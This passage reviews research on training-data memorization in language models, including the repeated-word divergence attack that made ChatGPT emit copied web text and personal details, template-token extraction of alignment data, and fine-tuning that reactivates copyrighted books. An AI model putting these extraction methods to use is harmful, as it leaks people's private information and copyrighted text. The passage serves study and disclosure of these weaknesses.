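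Correct continuations came largely from text with many copies. For 26 of Comma's 1,000 prompts, the prompt and its continuation appeared together at least ten times in the corpus. The model continued these correctly in 48.5% of outputs, which accounted for more than half of all correct continuations. For the 938 that appeared once, it did so in only 0.9% of outputs, so the first 50 tokens of a unique document were usually not enough to make the model reproduce what followed.

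The everyday sentences are a better test for misdirected retrieval because they had no connection with any particular document. They sometimes led into Bible passages or reading-comprehension texts. If a sentence had activated the stored trace of one of these texts, it should have done so repeatedly when the researchers sampled it ten times. For Comma, 72 of the 1,000 sentences led to a long match at least once, producing 94 long matches in total. Sentences that led to any long match therefore did so about 1.3 times in ten on average, or 1.8 times if repetitive loops are included. The equivalent figure in the prefix test is 3.8.

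Most of the matches from everyday sentences therefore look like occasional accidents during generation, much like GPT-2's drift into stored text, and there is little sign that a particular sentence reliably produces a particular passage. A few sentences could still have brought out the same passage almost every time without this showing in the averages. Those would be the ones to test further by rewriting the prompt.

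### Licences, coding exercises and passages that occur once

Without a prompt, the models mostly reproduced boilerplate. The researchers examined 100 matching outputs from each model and setting, taking full matches first and then the longest partial ones. Of Comma's 94 examples with at least 50 copied tokens, 50 contained a licence or copyright notice and 47 were largely code, with some overlap. OLMo 3 wrote coding exercises and code in 72 of 100. DFM Decoder reproduced standard notices from Danish newspapers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, such as announcements of auctions and summonses to the creditors of an estate.

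Prompting with a related sentence tended to produce boilerplate from that sentence's genre. After an academic-style sentence, for example, Comma often produced an open-access licence notice. The notice is closer to a response to a hidden cue than to default output. The sentence doesn't mention licences, but academic articles often include licence notices, and a model trained on such articles can learn the connection.

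If the copied text is the model's default output, it should have many copies in the corpus, and it usually did. But Barmina and colleagues also counted long matches whose first 50 tokens occurred exactly once in the corpus, which duplication alone can't explain. With no prompt, 6.6% of Comma's outputs contained such a match, compared with 5.1% in the prefix test. For DFM Decoder on Dynaword, the figures were 4.6% and 3.8%.

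Comma's unique passages might still be default output, though this needs checking. A notice or template can appear in thousands of documents with a different name or date each time. A 50-token stretch that includes the name will then occur only once, even though the model has seen nearly the same text many times. Near-copies are common in Dolma 3, where almost none of OLMo 3's long matches were unique, often because the corpus contained slightly different versions of the same document. If researchers counted near-copies as well as exact ones, they might find that some of Comma's unique passages are boilerplate. Any that remained would be the most worrying for privacy, since a model could then produce a text that appeared only once in its training data for a user who had typed nothing.

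All three models were base models rather than the chatbots people use, and Barmina and colleagues warn that chat training could change the rates in either direction. SIMPLETRACE finds only word-for-word or nearly word-for-word copies, so it would miss a close paraphrase. The everyday sentences were not a sample of what people type, and no setting covered the many real requests that mention a title, an author or a topic without quoting the text.

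### Near-empty prompts for chat models

Most of the models Kwon and Zou tested had been through chat training. A chatbot's messages are normally wrapped in a template of special tokens that mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Kwon and Zou left out the template, gave each model only one of their neutral openers, and let it write up to 4,096 tokens.

With the template, a model that received "Let's think step by step." would usually ask what the user wanted to think about, but without it the models wrote programs, stories, sermons and exam papers. Alibaba's Qwen models produced so many multiple-choice questions that Kwon and Zou suspect such questions were common in the training data.

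The outputs reflect all of a model's training, including the stages that turned it into an assistant, because removing the template does not undo chat training. In 6.8% of the study's outputs, the model got stuck repeating a phrase. For Qwen and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, more than a quarter of these stuck outputs contained polite chatbot phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to". Together AI's *What LLMs think*, a summary of the study from the company where Kwon works, therefore goes too far in describing the outputs as a glimpse of what the model learned "before alignment and prompting take over".

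Kwon and Zou did not search any training data, so they could not tell whether a DeepSeek model had memorized a data record it produced or had learned the format and made up the contents. The record contained a maths question labelled as coming from a human and an answer labelled as coming from GPT. People use this format to share ChatGPT conversations, and developers use collections of them as training data.

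Links to personal accounts raise the same problem as phone numbers. In their stuck outputs, Llama and Qwen sometimes repeated links to social media profiles. Many of the links did not work, but one output from Llama contained Facebook and Instagram links that still worked in January 2026. A model is unlikely to produce a long, unusual username that works on two sites by chance, so memorization is the more likely explanation for that output.

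### Template tokens as a hidden cue

If leaving out the template changes what a model writes, the template itself may be a cue. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. Developers usually introduce template tokens only in the later stages of training, when they teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Although the tokens don't refer to any subject, they appear alongside the data from those stages, so a model given only the tokens might reproduce that data.

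The main test used OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo series, whose developers published the 939,000 examples they used to train it to follow instructions. Barbero and colleagues compared the model's outputs with these examples by meaning as well as wording. They used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They scored each pair of texts by how similar their lists were, with identical texts scoring 1, and counted a score above 0.95 as a match.

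They then compared 1,000 outputs generated from the start-of-text token alone with 1,000 generated from that token followed by the marker that opens a user's turn. The closest training example to each output scored an average of 0.857 in the first group and 0.892 in the second. The marker moved the outputs towards the instruction data, as the hidden-cue explanation predicts.

However, if the marker were the whole cause, the resemblance should largely vanish without it, and the observed effect is smaller than that. A score of 0.857 is hard to interpret, because almost any text will have a fairly close neighbour among 939,000 examples. Average scores also don't show how many outputs were near-copies. It would be more informative to compare the share of outputs scoring above 0.95 with and without the marker, alongside the same figures for instruction data that OLMo 2 had never seen.

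The choice of measure matters even more here than it did for PROPME. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching by wording would miss at least nine in ten of the near-copies they found by meaning. OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same calculation and the same answer but different wrong options. Most people would call the output a copy, but it scored 0.986 by meaning and only 0.699 by wording, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. Matching by meaning also accepts looser matches. One output was a question about the height of a girl called Emily who was 54 inches tall and had a brother. Its closest match, with a score of 0.95, was about an Emily who was 55 inches tall and had a sister. A model could produce such a question because it had memorized that example or seen many school problems of the same type.

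Barbero and colleagues found exact copies, which are harder to dispute, in the model Open-Reasoner-Zero. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem and receives a reward if the answer is right. When the researchers gave it only the template, it wrote a maths question and worked out an answer. Some of the questions matched the training set word for word, including one about dividing polynomials.

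This is odd, because reinforcement learning rewards the answer and gives the model no direct reason to learn the question. Instruction training usually has the same feature, since developers adjust the model to predict the answer *A* when it already has the question *Q*. Barbero and colleagues suggest how the question could be learned anyway. After one small training step of size η, the log-probability of the question changes by approximately

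η × ∇log P(*A* | *Q*) · ∇log P(*Q*)

One ∇ term is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make the answer more likely, and the other is the direction that makes the question more likely. If the two point partly the same way, their product is positive, and training on the answer also makes the question more likely. The researchers present this as speculation and did not measure how often this happens.

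Many of the training questions became more likely after reinforcement learning, with some rising in probability from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This alone doesn't establish that the model memorized them during this stage. Training on maths problems will probably make a model assign higher probability to all maths problems, including new ones, and the comparison covered only problems from the training set. Some of the questions may also have been in the earlier training data of Qwen 2.5, the starting model. Running the same comparison on similar problems from outside the training set would show how much of the rise was specific to the training problems.

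Barbero and colleagues tested only open models, whose users control the template. A company that runs its own chatbot adds the template to every message, so its customers cannot remove it or send it by itself.

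## Repeated words and random tokens as prompts

Users can't remove ChatGPT's chat template, but in 2023 researchers got the model to write like a base model by asking it to repeat one word forever. ChatGPT repeated the word several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from web pages. This behavior is called divergence, which means that a model stops following its instruction, typically an instruction to repeat a word, and produces something else.

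### How researchers traced ChatGPT's output to the web

Nasr and colleagues had first tried giving ChatGPT a few tokens of text to continue, a method that worked on open models. Of the 50 million tokens ChatGPT produced, only 0.02% belonged to a copied stretch of at least 50 tokens. The figure was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but not to hold a conversation. Based on these numbers, chat training seemed to have almost stopped the copying.

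Nasr and colleagues discovered the effect of the repeated word on 11 July 2023. Other people noticed it in early August but didn't realise that some of the model's output was training data. The researchers told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing, to give the company time to respond.

OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers combined four public training corpora into a 9-terabyte substitute and searched it for matches of at least 50 tokens. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. Several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, from a website's terms of service, was over 4,000. The model could not plausibly have produced these passages by chance, especially a bitcoin address and working web links that contained random strings.

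The automatic search would have missed any copied page outside the collection. To estimate how many it missed, the researchers searched Google by hand for the text of 494 outputs. They found copied text in 150 of them, while the automatic search had found it in only 70. Part of that difference arises because the hand search also accepted near-exact copies.

A prefix test would have understated how much ChatGPT had memorized. When the researchers took the 1,000 longest recovered passages and gave ChatGPT everything except the last 50 tokens, it completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while the instruct model completed 75%. ChatGPT had already produced all of these passages, so its low score reflects how it responds to such prompts. The instruct model had probably gone through different later training, so its high score suggests that both models learned the passages in pretraining.

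In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorized personal information, such as a phone number or an email address. When an output seemed to contain personal details, those details appeared in the collection 85.8% of the time. A phone number from a diverged ChatGPT was therefore much more likely to be memorized than made up, though this doesn't show whether the same is true of numbers that a chatbot gives in an ordinary conversation.

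The most productive repeated words led to over 100 times as much copied text as the least productive ones. The word also had some influence on which text the model copied. Prompts with "book" or "poem" led to paragraphs from novels and to whole poems, including "The Raven".

The effect occurred only with single-token words. After the instruct model had repeated such a word 250 times, the probability that it would repeat the word again fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. With words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99% for several thousand repeats. Nasr and colleagues had no explanation for this difference.

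### Later tests on Gemini

Google has since made the repeated-token test part of its evaluations. For the *Gemini 2.5* technical report (2025), the company ran 3,750 prompts that used 125 different characters, each a single token. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59% of the time, and the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite about 69%. When a model diverged, Google classed roughly 0.2% of the text as memorized, often boilerplate code or web content.

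If the 0.2% is a share of outputs, it amounts to about four in the whole test:

3,750 × 0.59 × 0.002 ≈ 4.4

If Gemini's rate is a share of the text, we can compare it with ChatGPT's. Nasr and colleagues' 150-fold increase over 0.02% implies that about 3% of ChatGPT's output was copied text, 15 times Gemini's rate. But Google used single characters, while Nasr and colleagues used words, and the choice of word alone can change the yield a hundredfold. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much less Gemini has memorized.

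The fall from 69% to 59% is also hard to interpret. Google found that when a model did not diverge, it had often refused to repeat the character or misunderstood the request. A model that refuses more often will diverge less often, even if it is no better at repeating.

A model can diverge from its task very often and still recite very little of its training data. Nasr and colleagues described their attack as specific to ChatGPT, and they suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on the same data many times. In support, they found that models trained for more passes over a dataset reproduced more of it. On this account, the repeated word only makes the model diverge, and how much it then recites depends on how much it has memorized.

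These figures describe models that Google has since replaced. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains no figures for divergence or memorization, and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) refers readers to the earlier card for its evaluation approach. The company had reached Gemini 4 Argon by October 2026, according to its *Model cards* index.

### Why a run of one word resembles the start of a text

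A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its internal state, and every layer of the model updates that state. In an attention layer, a token draws on itself and on the tokens before it. The layer gives each of these a weight α and adds up their contributions v in proportion:

output for token i = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ, where the weights add up to 1

An attention layer's weights must add up to 1, so the layer has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. Models tend to put the surplus on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

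An experiment in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) supports this account. Small models trained to make a prediction at every position put an average of 31.6% of their attention on the first token. Otherwise identical models trained only to answer a final question put 4.9% there and retrieved information about equally well. However, one of the three models in the first group did not develop a strong sink and put only 8.9% of its attention there.

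*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced how Llama 2 creates its attention sink. The first attention layer marks the opening token. Its heads mostly attend to tokens other than the one they are updating, but the opening token has nothing before it and can only attend to itself. This gives it a state that a single neuron can separate from the states of all later tokens. In the next layer, two neurons respond to the mark and make the opening token's state far larger than the others. Later layers then attend heavily to that token.

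The first layer recognizes the opening token by the fact that it can attend only to itself, not by its position. This fails in a long run of one word, where nearly everything a token can attend to is a copy of itself. The layer marks the copies too, and the same two neurons enlarge them, so the later layers treat hundreds of tokens in the middle of the text as if each were the opening one.

Yona and colleagues also proved that if an instruction is followed by n copies of one token, then as n grows, the model's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of that token when it appears alone.

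The first layer shows why. The copies all contribute the same v, so the output at the last copy is

(α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ) + (1 − α₁ − … − αₖ)v

where the first bracket comes from the instruction. A token standing alone gives all its attention to itself, so its output is simply v. The gap between the two outputs is

α₁(v₁ − v) + … + αₖ(vₖ − v)

The instruction shares a total weight of 1 with more and more copies, and there is a limit to how much more weight one token can get than another. Each α is therefore at most a constant divided by n, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The usual position encodings don't prevent this, because they affect the weights but not the contributions. The result extends to later layers because a small enough change in a layer's input makes only a small change in its output.

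Suppose that attention is spread evenly and the instruction is 20 tokens long. After 20 copies of the word, the instruction receives half of the attention. After 1,000 copies it receives 2%, and after 4,000 it receives 0.5%.

A model predicts the next token from its representation of the last token. If that representation is the same with and without the instruction, the instruction doesn't affect the prediction, even though it is still in the input. The model then continues as if it had been given the word "poem" without a request to do anything with it.

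Nasr and colleagues had made a related guess, that a run of repeats imitates the special token between documents. They found that some of Llama's internal values for repeated tokens came to resemble those for its start-of-text token. The theorem leads to a slightly different prediction, that the repeated word remains as the apparent opening of a document. This fits the poems that followed "poem" better than a complete reset would, but several hundred copies of "poem" might also steer a model towards poetry for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

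The theorem may also explain why only single-token words worked. If a word has two tokens, a long run of it alternates between them, and the attention layer outputs a mixture of their contributions. The mixture does not approach what either token would produce alone, however long the run.

### Removing the neurons

The theorem concerns what happens as the number of copies grows without limit, so it can't predict how many it takes in a real model. Yona and colleagues found that it took about 450 copies to create sinks in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1, about 1,000 in Llama 2 of the same size, 1,200 in a version of Mistral and 4,000 in a version of Llama 3. Some words never created sinks in Llama 2, which could partly explain why the choice of word mattered so much with ChatGPT.

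To test whether the neurons they had identified were responsible for the enlarged internal states, the researchers set those neurons' output to zero and ran the models on repeated words again. The states shrank for both the opening token and the repeats, which is good evidence that the same few neurons enlarge both. But the researchers measured only the size of the states, so the result doesn't show that the enlargement makes a model abandon its instruction.

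A second intervention comes closer to that. The researchers left the opening token alone and held a sink neuron at its ordinary level for every later token. They gave two examples of prompts that made Llama 1 diverge, and reported that the edit corrected the behaviour. The edit did little damage elsewhere: no score on five standard benchmarks moved by more than two percentage points in any of the three models tested. However, divergence rates with and without the edit would have been much stronger evidence than two examples.

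Later work found the same confusion in other models. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), the internal states of Qwen3-4B and BLOOM became almost uniform when the input was one repeated token, so every position behaved like a sink. Unlike all the models that Yona and colleagues tested, BLOOM doesn't use rotary position encoding (RoPE). *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) scored how strongly the first token acts as a sink in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. With the sink threshold set at 0.3, runs of identical tokens scored at most 0.006, while less uniform sequences scored between 0.37 and 0.90. The difference was much smaller at a threshold of 0.2, so repetition seems to reduce attention to the first token without removing it.

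Sinks may not explain every case of divergence. Llama 2 70B stopped repeating in 78% of the 500 runs by Ko and colleagues, even though the prompts were short and the outputs were at most 512 tokens long, well below the 1,000 copies that the smaller Llama 2 needed. The larger model may need fewer copies. It is also a base model, and a run of one word eventually stops in ordinary documents, so some of these divergences may need no special mechanism.

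The evidence connecting sinks to memorized text is weaker still. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that how the leak happens "remains unclear". Their main example comes from Pythia, a model with public training data, which wrote about 3D printing after a prompt that repeated one short word. The text resembles a page in the training data, but it is a paraphrase, and a model trained on many pages about 3D printing could have written it without memorizing any of them. The theorem explains how a model loses its instruction, but not why it then recites a document instead of writing a new one.

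### Random tokens and the rise in uncertainty

Ko and colleagues studied what happens just before a model starts to recite. They also tried prompts of 20 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, which contain no instruction to erase. The table gives, for three base models, the share of 500 outputs that contained an exact 50-token match. The last row is for prompts of five consecutive tokens from Wikipedia.

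| Prompt | Llama 2 70B | Llama 1 65B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeated token | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 20 random tokens | 10.8% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 8.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |

For Llama 2, random tokens produced 54 matches and repetition produced one. Repetition may produce so few because it often leaves the model in a loop. Even after a model had stopped repeating the original token, it often repeated the same sentence, and the researchers excluded very repetitive matches.

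Chat training made a large difference here too. Random tokens led to a match in 1.2% of outputs from the chat versions of Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, and in none from the smaller chat version of Llama 3.1. Repeated words produced no matches in any of the three.

Ko and colleagues attribute the copying to confusion. In the run that ended in Psalm 23, entropy, their measure of the model's uncertainty, rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens before the psalm began. In runs that ended in meaningless text or plain repetition, any rise was usually smaller or shorter. They concluded that a sustained rise is not enough to produce memorized text, but that "the absence of this signal appears to preclude it".

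The results show that high entropy is not enough to produce a match. With random tokens as prompts, average entropy was only about half a bit lower in runs without a match than in runs with one, and runs without a match made up 89% of all Llama 2 runs.

The evidence that entropy must rise before the model reproduces a memorized passage is much weaker. With repeated tokens, Llama 2 produced only one match, a psalm, even when up to ten of the 50 tokens could differ. Random tokens produced enough matches to look for exceptions, but the published comparison gives only averages, which could be the same even if entropy didn't rise before a fair number of the passages. A necessary condition has to hold in every case, so the relevant figure is the lowest entropy before any of the 54 matches.

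The two averages also come from different positions, just before the copied passage in runs with a match and at the start of the output in the others. If a copied passage began at the start of the output, the five tokens before it would belong to the random prompt, and no model can predict random tokens. Some of the extra half a bit could therefore come from the prompt.

A model's uncertainty should rise whenever it finishes one text and starts another, whether the new text is copied or original, because almost anything could come next. The rise before the psalm may therefore show only that Llama 2 was starting a new text. Linking the rise to memorization would require comparing it with the rise at similar points where the model went on to write something original.

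The Wikipedia row gives another reason to doubt that confusion causes the copying. Five tokens from an encyclopedia are much less confusing than 20 random ones, yet they led to copying almost as often. The largest gap in the table, 54 matches against 43 for Llama 2, is small enough that it could be due to chance. The two kinds of prompt might reach similar rates for different reasons, since a short piece of real text gives the model a weak cue. But a base model given little context might also recite at about this rate however confused it is.

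### Which explanation these results favour

Default output best explains these results. Repetition removes the instruction and random tokens never contained one, so the model has little information about what to write and produces the kinds of document it saw in training. The boilerplate from Gemini is typical, as are some of the copied passages that Ko and colleagues printed. In one, a software download page, the model had changed the app's name and the file size but kept the rest of the template.

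Two of the ChatGPT results don't fit the simplest version of this explanation, in which a model keeps reproducing a few texts that have many copies. Over 93% of the memorized passages appeared only once in all the output, and changing the repeated word had a large effect, whereas default output should depend little on which weak prompt the model receives. The model may instead be starting a new document, with the repeated word as a weak cue to its type, and some of these documents are ones it has memorized. For example, the word "poem" makes a poem more likely but does little to select "The Raven".

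We can learn little from these findings about meaningful prompts that bring out text on another subject. The convergence theorem depends on a long run of identical tokens. A request to Gemini for a pharmacy's phone number contains a handful of different words, with no repeated copies to dilute them, so the model still has the question when it answers. Repeated or random tokens also can't show misdirected retrieval, because they have no subject.

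Uncertainty probably doesn't connect the two cases, although a sensible question can also leave a model unsure of what comes next. Ivgi and colleagues found no recitation when they forced models into uncertainty, and the everyday sentences that Barmina and colleagues used rarely led to long matches. If a prompt about one subject does reliably bring out a stored text about another, the cause is probably how the model uses the prompt to select that text, rather than the loss of the prompt.

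## Training experiments in which the text and the cue are known

In the experiments described so far, researchers had to work backwards from a match with text already in the training data, which makes causes hard to separate. A model that reproduces a licence may have memorized it because it was trained on thousands of copies or because the wording is easy to predict, and much-copied text is often predictable. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting text. They choose a passage, decide at random how often to add it to the training data, and compare the result with passages they left out.

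### Planting text at random

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models in pairs. Both models in a pair learned from the same web pages, and they differed only in that one also received planted book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. The researchers chose at random how many copies of each text to plant, from 0 to 256, and removed web pages that already contained it. The texts with no copies show how often a model gets the words right by luck. The planted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training corpus, and the models that received it did as well on general tests as those that didn't.

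Accuracy depended on the cue and on the direction of the question. With 16 copies of an invented biography, the larger model filled in a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained all the text before that detail. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt gave only the person's name. The models did little better than chance at picking a user's personality from ten descriptions when given a username from a memorized chat log, but the best model picked the right username from ten candidates 34% of the time when given the description.

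Random strings make even better planted text, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. *Hubble* used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-token strings. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model of the same name, describes planting random strings and made-up personal details 10, 100 or 1,000 times and holding out another set for comparison. To avoid the expense of pretraining a model for each question, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran several planting experiments in a single pretraining run.

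The prompts in *Hubble*'s tests of the biographies include at least the person's name, so the tests measure cued recall. To study uncued reproduction, researchers have to plant a text in the training data and then prompt the model with something else.

### Email addresses after unrelated prompts

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They inserted email addresses from the energy company Enron into Wikipedia passages, each appearing once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result, which means they trained the finished model further on this smaller dataset. Then they prompted the model with 25,000 random ten-token snippets from web pages and searched the outputs for the planted addresses.

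After three passes over the full dataset, the model produced 283 different addresses. A model trained on half as many addresses produced only 57. Adding addresses also made the model up to about 7.5 times as likely to produce those already in the dataset.

The prompts did not point to any address, except for the occasional snippet that happened to contain a matching name. Default output is a good explanation for the addresses the model produced. Every fine-tuning passage contained email addresses, so the model learned to write addresses whatever the subject, and some of those it wrote were real.

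Some addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on other text, which Borkar and colleagues call assisted memorization. For four such addresses, they returned to the point where the model had first seen the address and continued the training with different text, seven times for each address. The address became extractable in 36% of these trials on average, so whether it does depends on what the model learns next.

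Names seem to be part of the reason. When the researchers removed later training text that shared a name with one of the delayed addresses, the model no longer produced 167 of 177 addresses (94%). That figure overstates the effect, because about 64% of attempts also failed in the trials with different text. This comparison rests on only four addresses, but it suggests some of the 167 would have disappeared after any change to the training text.

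### When a new fact spreads to other questions

A model can also use a word from a new text where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, call this priming. In one example, they trained a model on a strange passage about hurricanes that ended with the claim that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

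The researchers used 1,320 texts, most of them odd in some way, built around 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. For each keyword they had 110 texts, which ranged from plain facts through tall stories to scrambled words. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each text separately by putting it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of other training data. Then they gave the model unfinished sentences on the same theme, such as one about the usual colour of sand, and calculated

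priming score = average of P(keyword | sentence) after training ÷ P(keyword | sentence) before training

The memorization score is the same ratio, calculated with the text's own opening instead of the unfinished sentences. A word can have a high ratio and still rarely appear in the model's output. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the score is 100, but the model will still almost always write something else. The researchers therefore also sampled text from the model and found that the keyword appeared more often as the score rose.

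The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its text before training. The keyword tended to spread if the model had given it a probability below about 1 in 1,000, and hardly did above that level. The relationship held even among the 110 texts for each keyword, which share the same starting model and test sentences and therefore the same denominator in the score, so the lower base that rare words start from can't fully explain it. It also held across the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. Three exposures to a text were enough to produce it, even with 20 training steps between exposures.

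A colour word spread mostly to other sentences about colours, and much less to sentences about countries or jobs. The test sentences were therefore unrelated to the story but related to the keyword, because completing them required the same kind of word. Surprise predicted priming much less well when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data.

Two changes to training reduced priming. The first was to rewrite the text so that it led up to the surprising word, for example by describing a bright red-orange before naming vermilion. In the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. Some of that drop could have come from choosing the most extreme cases, which tend to look milder when measured again. But this rewriting worked better than two other kinds, so the lead-up probably helped. The second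 was to discard the largest 8% of the changes training made to the model's parameters. In PaLM 2 this cut priming by a median of 96%, while the model still retained the text.

Sun and colleagues could not explain why surprise leads to priming. One possible explanation is that learning a surprising word requires a larger change to the model, which also affects its responses to other prompts. Consistent with this, memorization and priming rose together during training in PaLM 2, but they did not in Llama or Gemma.

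The study is about single words and the facts attached to them. It doesn't show that a model will recite a long passage in the wrong place, because reciting a passage takes more than one likely word.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tested what happens to facts a model already knows when it learns new ones. Accuracy on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed level, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

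Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, offer a possible reason. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university, and trained a model on some of these facts before fine-tuning it on questions. When all the fine-tuning questions of one kind, such as those about degree subjects, concerned people absent from the earlier training, the model's accuracy on that kind of question fell by more than half, even for people included in that training. Its attention to the person's name also fell, and it relied more on the surrounding words. Errors spread to other questions mainly when the wording overlapped, and similarity of meaning mattered less.

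This looks more like misdirected retrieval than anything in the earlier experiments did. A model that gives too little weight to the name and too much to the phrasing could answer a question about one person with another person's details. Something similar might happen when a user asks for a pharmacy's phone number and gets a stranger's, though Dang and colleagues did not test phone numbers. Their evidence on attention is also mostly correlational. Adding some familiar facts late in training restored attention to the names and reduced the errors, but it could have reduced the errors in other ways too.

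### Text that came back after random noise

A model can store a text in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and still not output it when prompted, as ChatGPT's failures on the prefix test showed. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish what a model stores from what it outputs. They studied text already in the training data of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B rather than planting their own. The developers of both models had published that data, its order and many saved versions of each model.

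One experiment tested passages that the model had seen once, early in training, and that were too varied to compress well. In a prefix test, each saved version of the model received the first 32 tokens of a passage and generated the next 64. The score was the number of tokens that would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to get the true text. A passage could need more than 50 changes at one point and fewer than 10 later, although the model had not seen it again. Over the whole set, recall improved about as often as it worsened.

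Duan and colleagues suspected that later training was acting on these memories like random noise. To test this, they took the version that had failed, added a small random number to every weight, and ran the prefix test again. They did this 200 times for each passage and kept the output closest to it. This recovered passages that the model would later recall on its own. It did not recover the two comparison groups, which were passages the model had seen but never recalled and passages it had not yet reached in training. Sampling 200 outputs at each of four levels of randomness, without changing the weights, didn't recover the lost passages.

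Random noise contains no information about the passage. Picking the best of 200 outputs adds a little, but at most

log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits

which is far too little to specify 64 tokens of varied text. The rest must come from the prompt and the weights. This is good evidence that a model can hold the information it needs to write a passage while failing to write it.

It is less clear whether the model got that information from a single exposure. Two of the published examples are a blog's disclaimer about product claims and an automatic reply that sends Spanish speakers to another Ubuntu chat channel. Both are boilerplate, and similar versions probably exist on many pages. Duan and colleagues used deduplicated corpora and repeated part of the analysis without passages that shared 30 consecutive tokens with another training text. But the disclaimer has only about 25 tokens of stock wording before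 the blog's own name appears, so the filter could miss copies on other blogs.

The comparison passages don't settle this, because they may have been harder to predict. Even before the noise, the model gave the recoverable passages a much higher probability than the others. Duan and colleagues propose this as a test for hidden memories, but one would expect the same result if the model had seen near-copies. Adding noise to a pair of *Hubble* models would be a better test. If noise brought out a planted passage only in the model that had trained on it, near-copies could not be the reason.

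*Hubble* also gives some reason to doubt that such memories usually last. When Wei and colleagues planted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained it. Both results can be right, since Duan and colleagues selected the few passages that resurfaced, whereas Wei and colleagues measured averages, which could hide a few retained passages.

The recovered text was still cued. Every test began with the passage's own opening, and the researchers needed the true text to tell which of the 200 outputs was closest. But the experiment does show that a change unrelated to a text can make that text retrievable.

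### Training on one novelist and recalling others

Fine-tuning, which both developers and customers do, can lead a model to reproduce books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 only on novels by Haruki Murakami. The models then reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors, in response to prompts that described a passage without containing it. The longest copied stretches exceeded 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had responded to similar prompts with original prose, copying no more than 26 words in a row.

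Liu and colleagues measured what share of a book's words the outputs covered, over many attempts, with matches of at least five consecutive words. The average across authors was 48.5%, compared with 7.4% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. Five words is a short match, though, and about three quarters of the covered words belonged to matches of fewer than ten. Only 5.6% belonged to matches of 50 words or more, which works out at

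48.5% × 0.056 ≈ 2.7%

of a typical book. The average hides large differences. For *Coraline*, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of the book in stretches of at least 50 words.

Liu and colleagues used several controls to find out what kind of training had this effect. Five random pairings of training author and test author gave much the same results, so the effect was not specific to training on Murakami. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about as strong an effect when the researchers tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on simple machine-written stories had little effect. They conclude that fine-tuning on text the model saw in pretraining reactivates other text from the same stage.

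The controls fit that conclusion but don't establish it. Woolf's novels differ from simple generated stories in style and difficulty as well as in whether the model had seen them before. The comparison also used only one test book. Fine-tuning on new literary novels, published after the models' training data was collected, would separate the effect of prior exposure from that of style and difficulty. If those novels worked as well as Woolf's, literary style would be the better explanation.

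The evidence that a model can store text without reproducing it is stronger here, because Meta released both the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B. On the books tested, coverage reached 92% in the base model but only 10 to 25% in the instruction-trained one. Fine-tuning the instruction-trained model on Murakami's novels raised coverage to between 50 and 80%. Since those novels don't contain the other authors' sentences, the model must have retained them through instruction training.

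The prompts described the passages the researchers wanted, so the main result is cued recall. However, the models often produced a different passage from the same book. This was true of 40% of the copied stretches longer than 20 words for GPT-4o, 21% for Gemini and 14% for DeepSeek. One passage from *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts.

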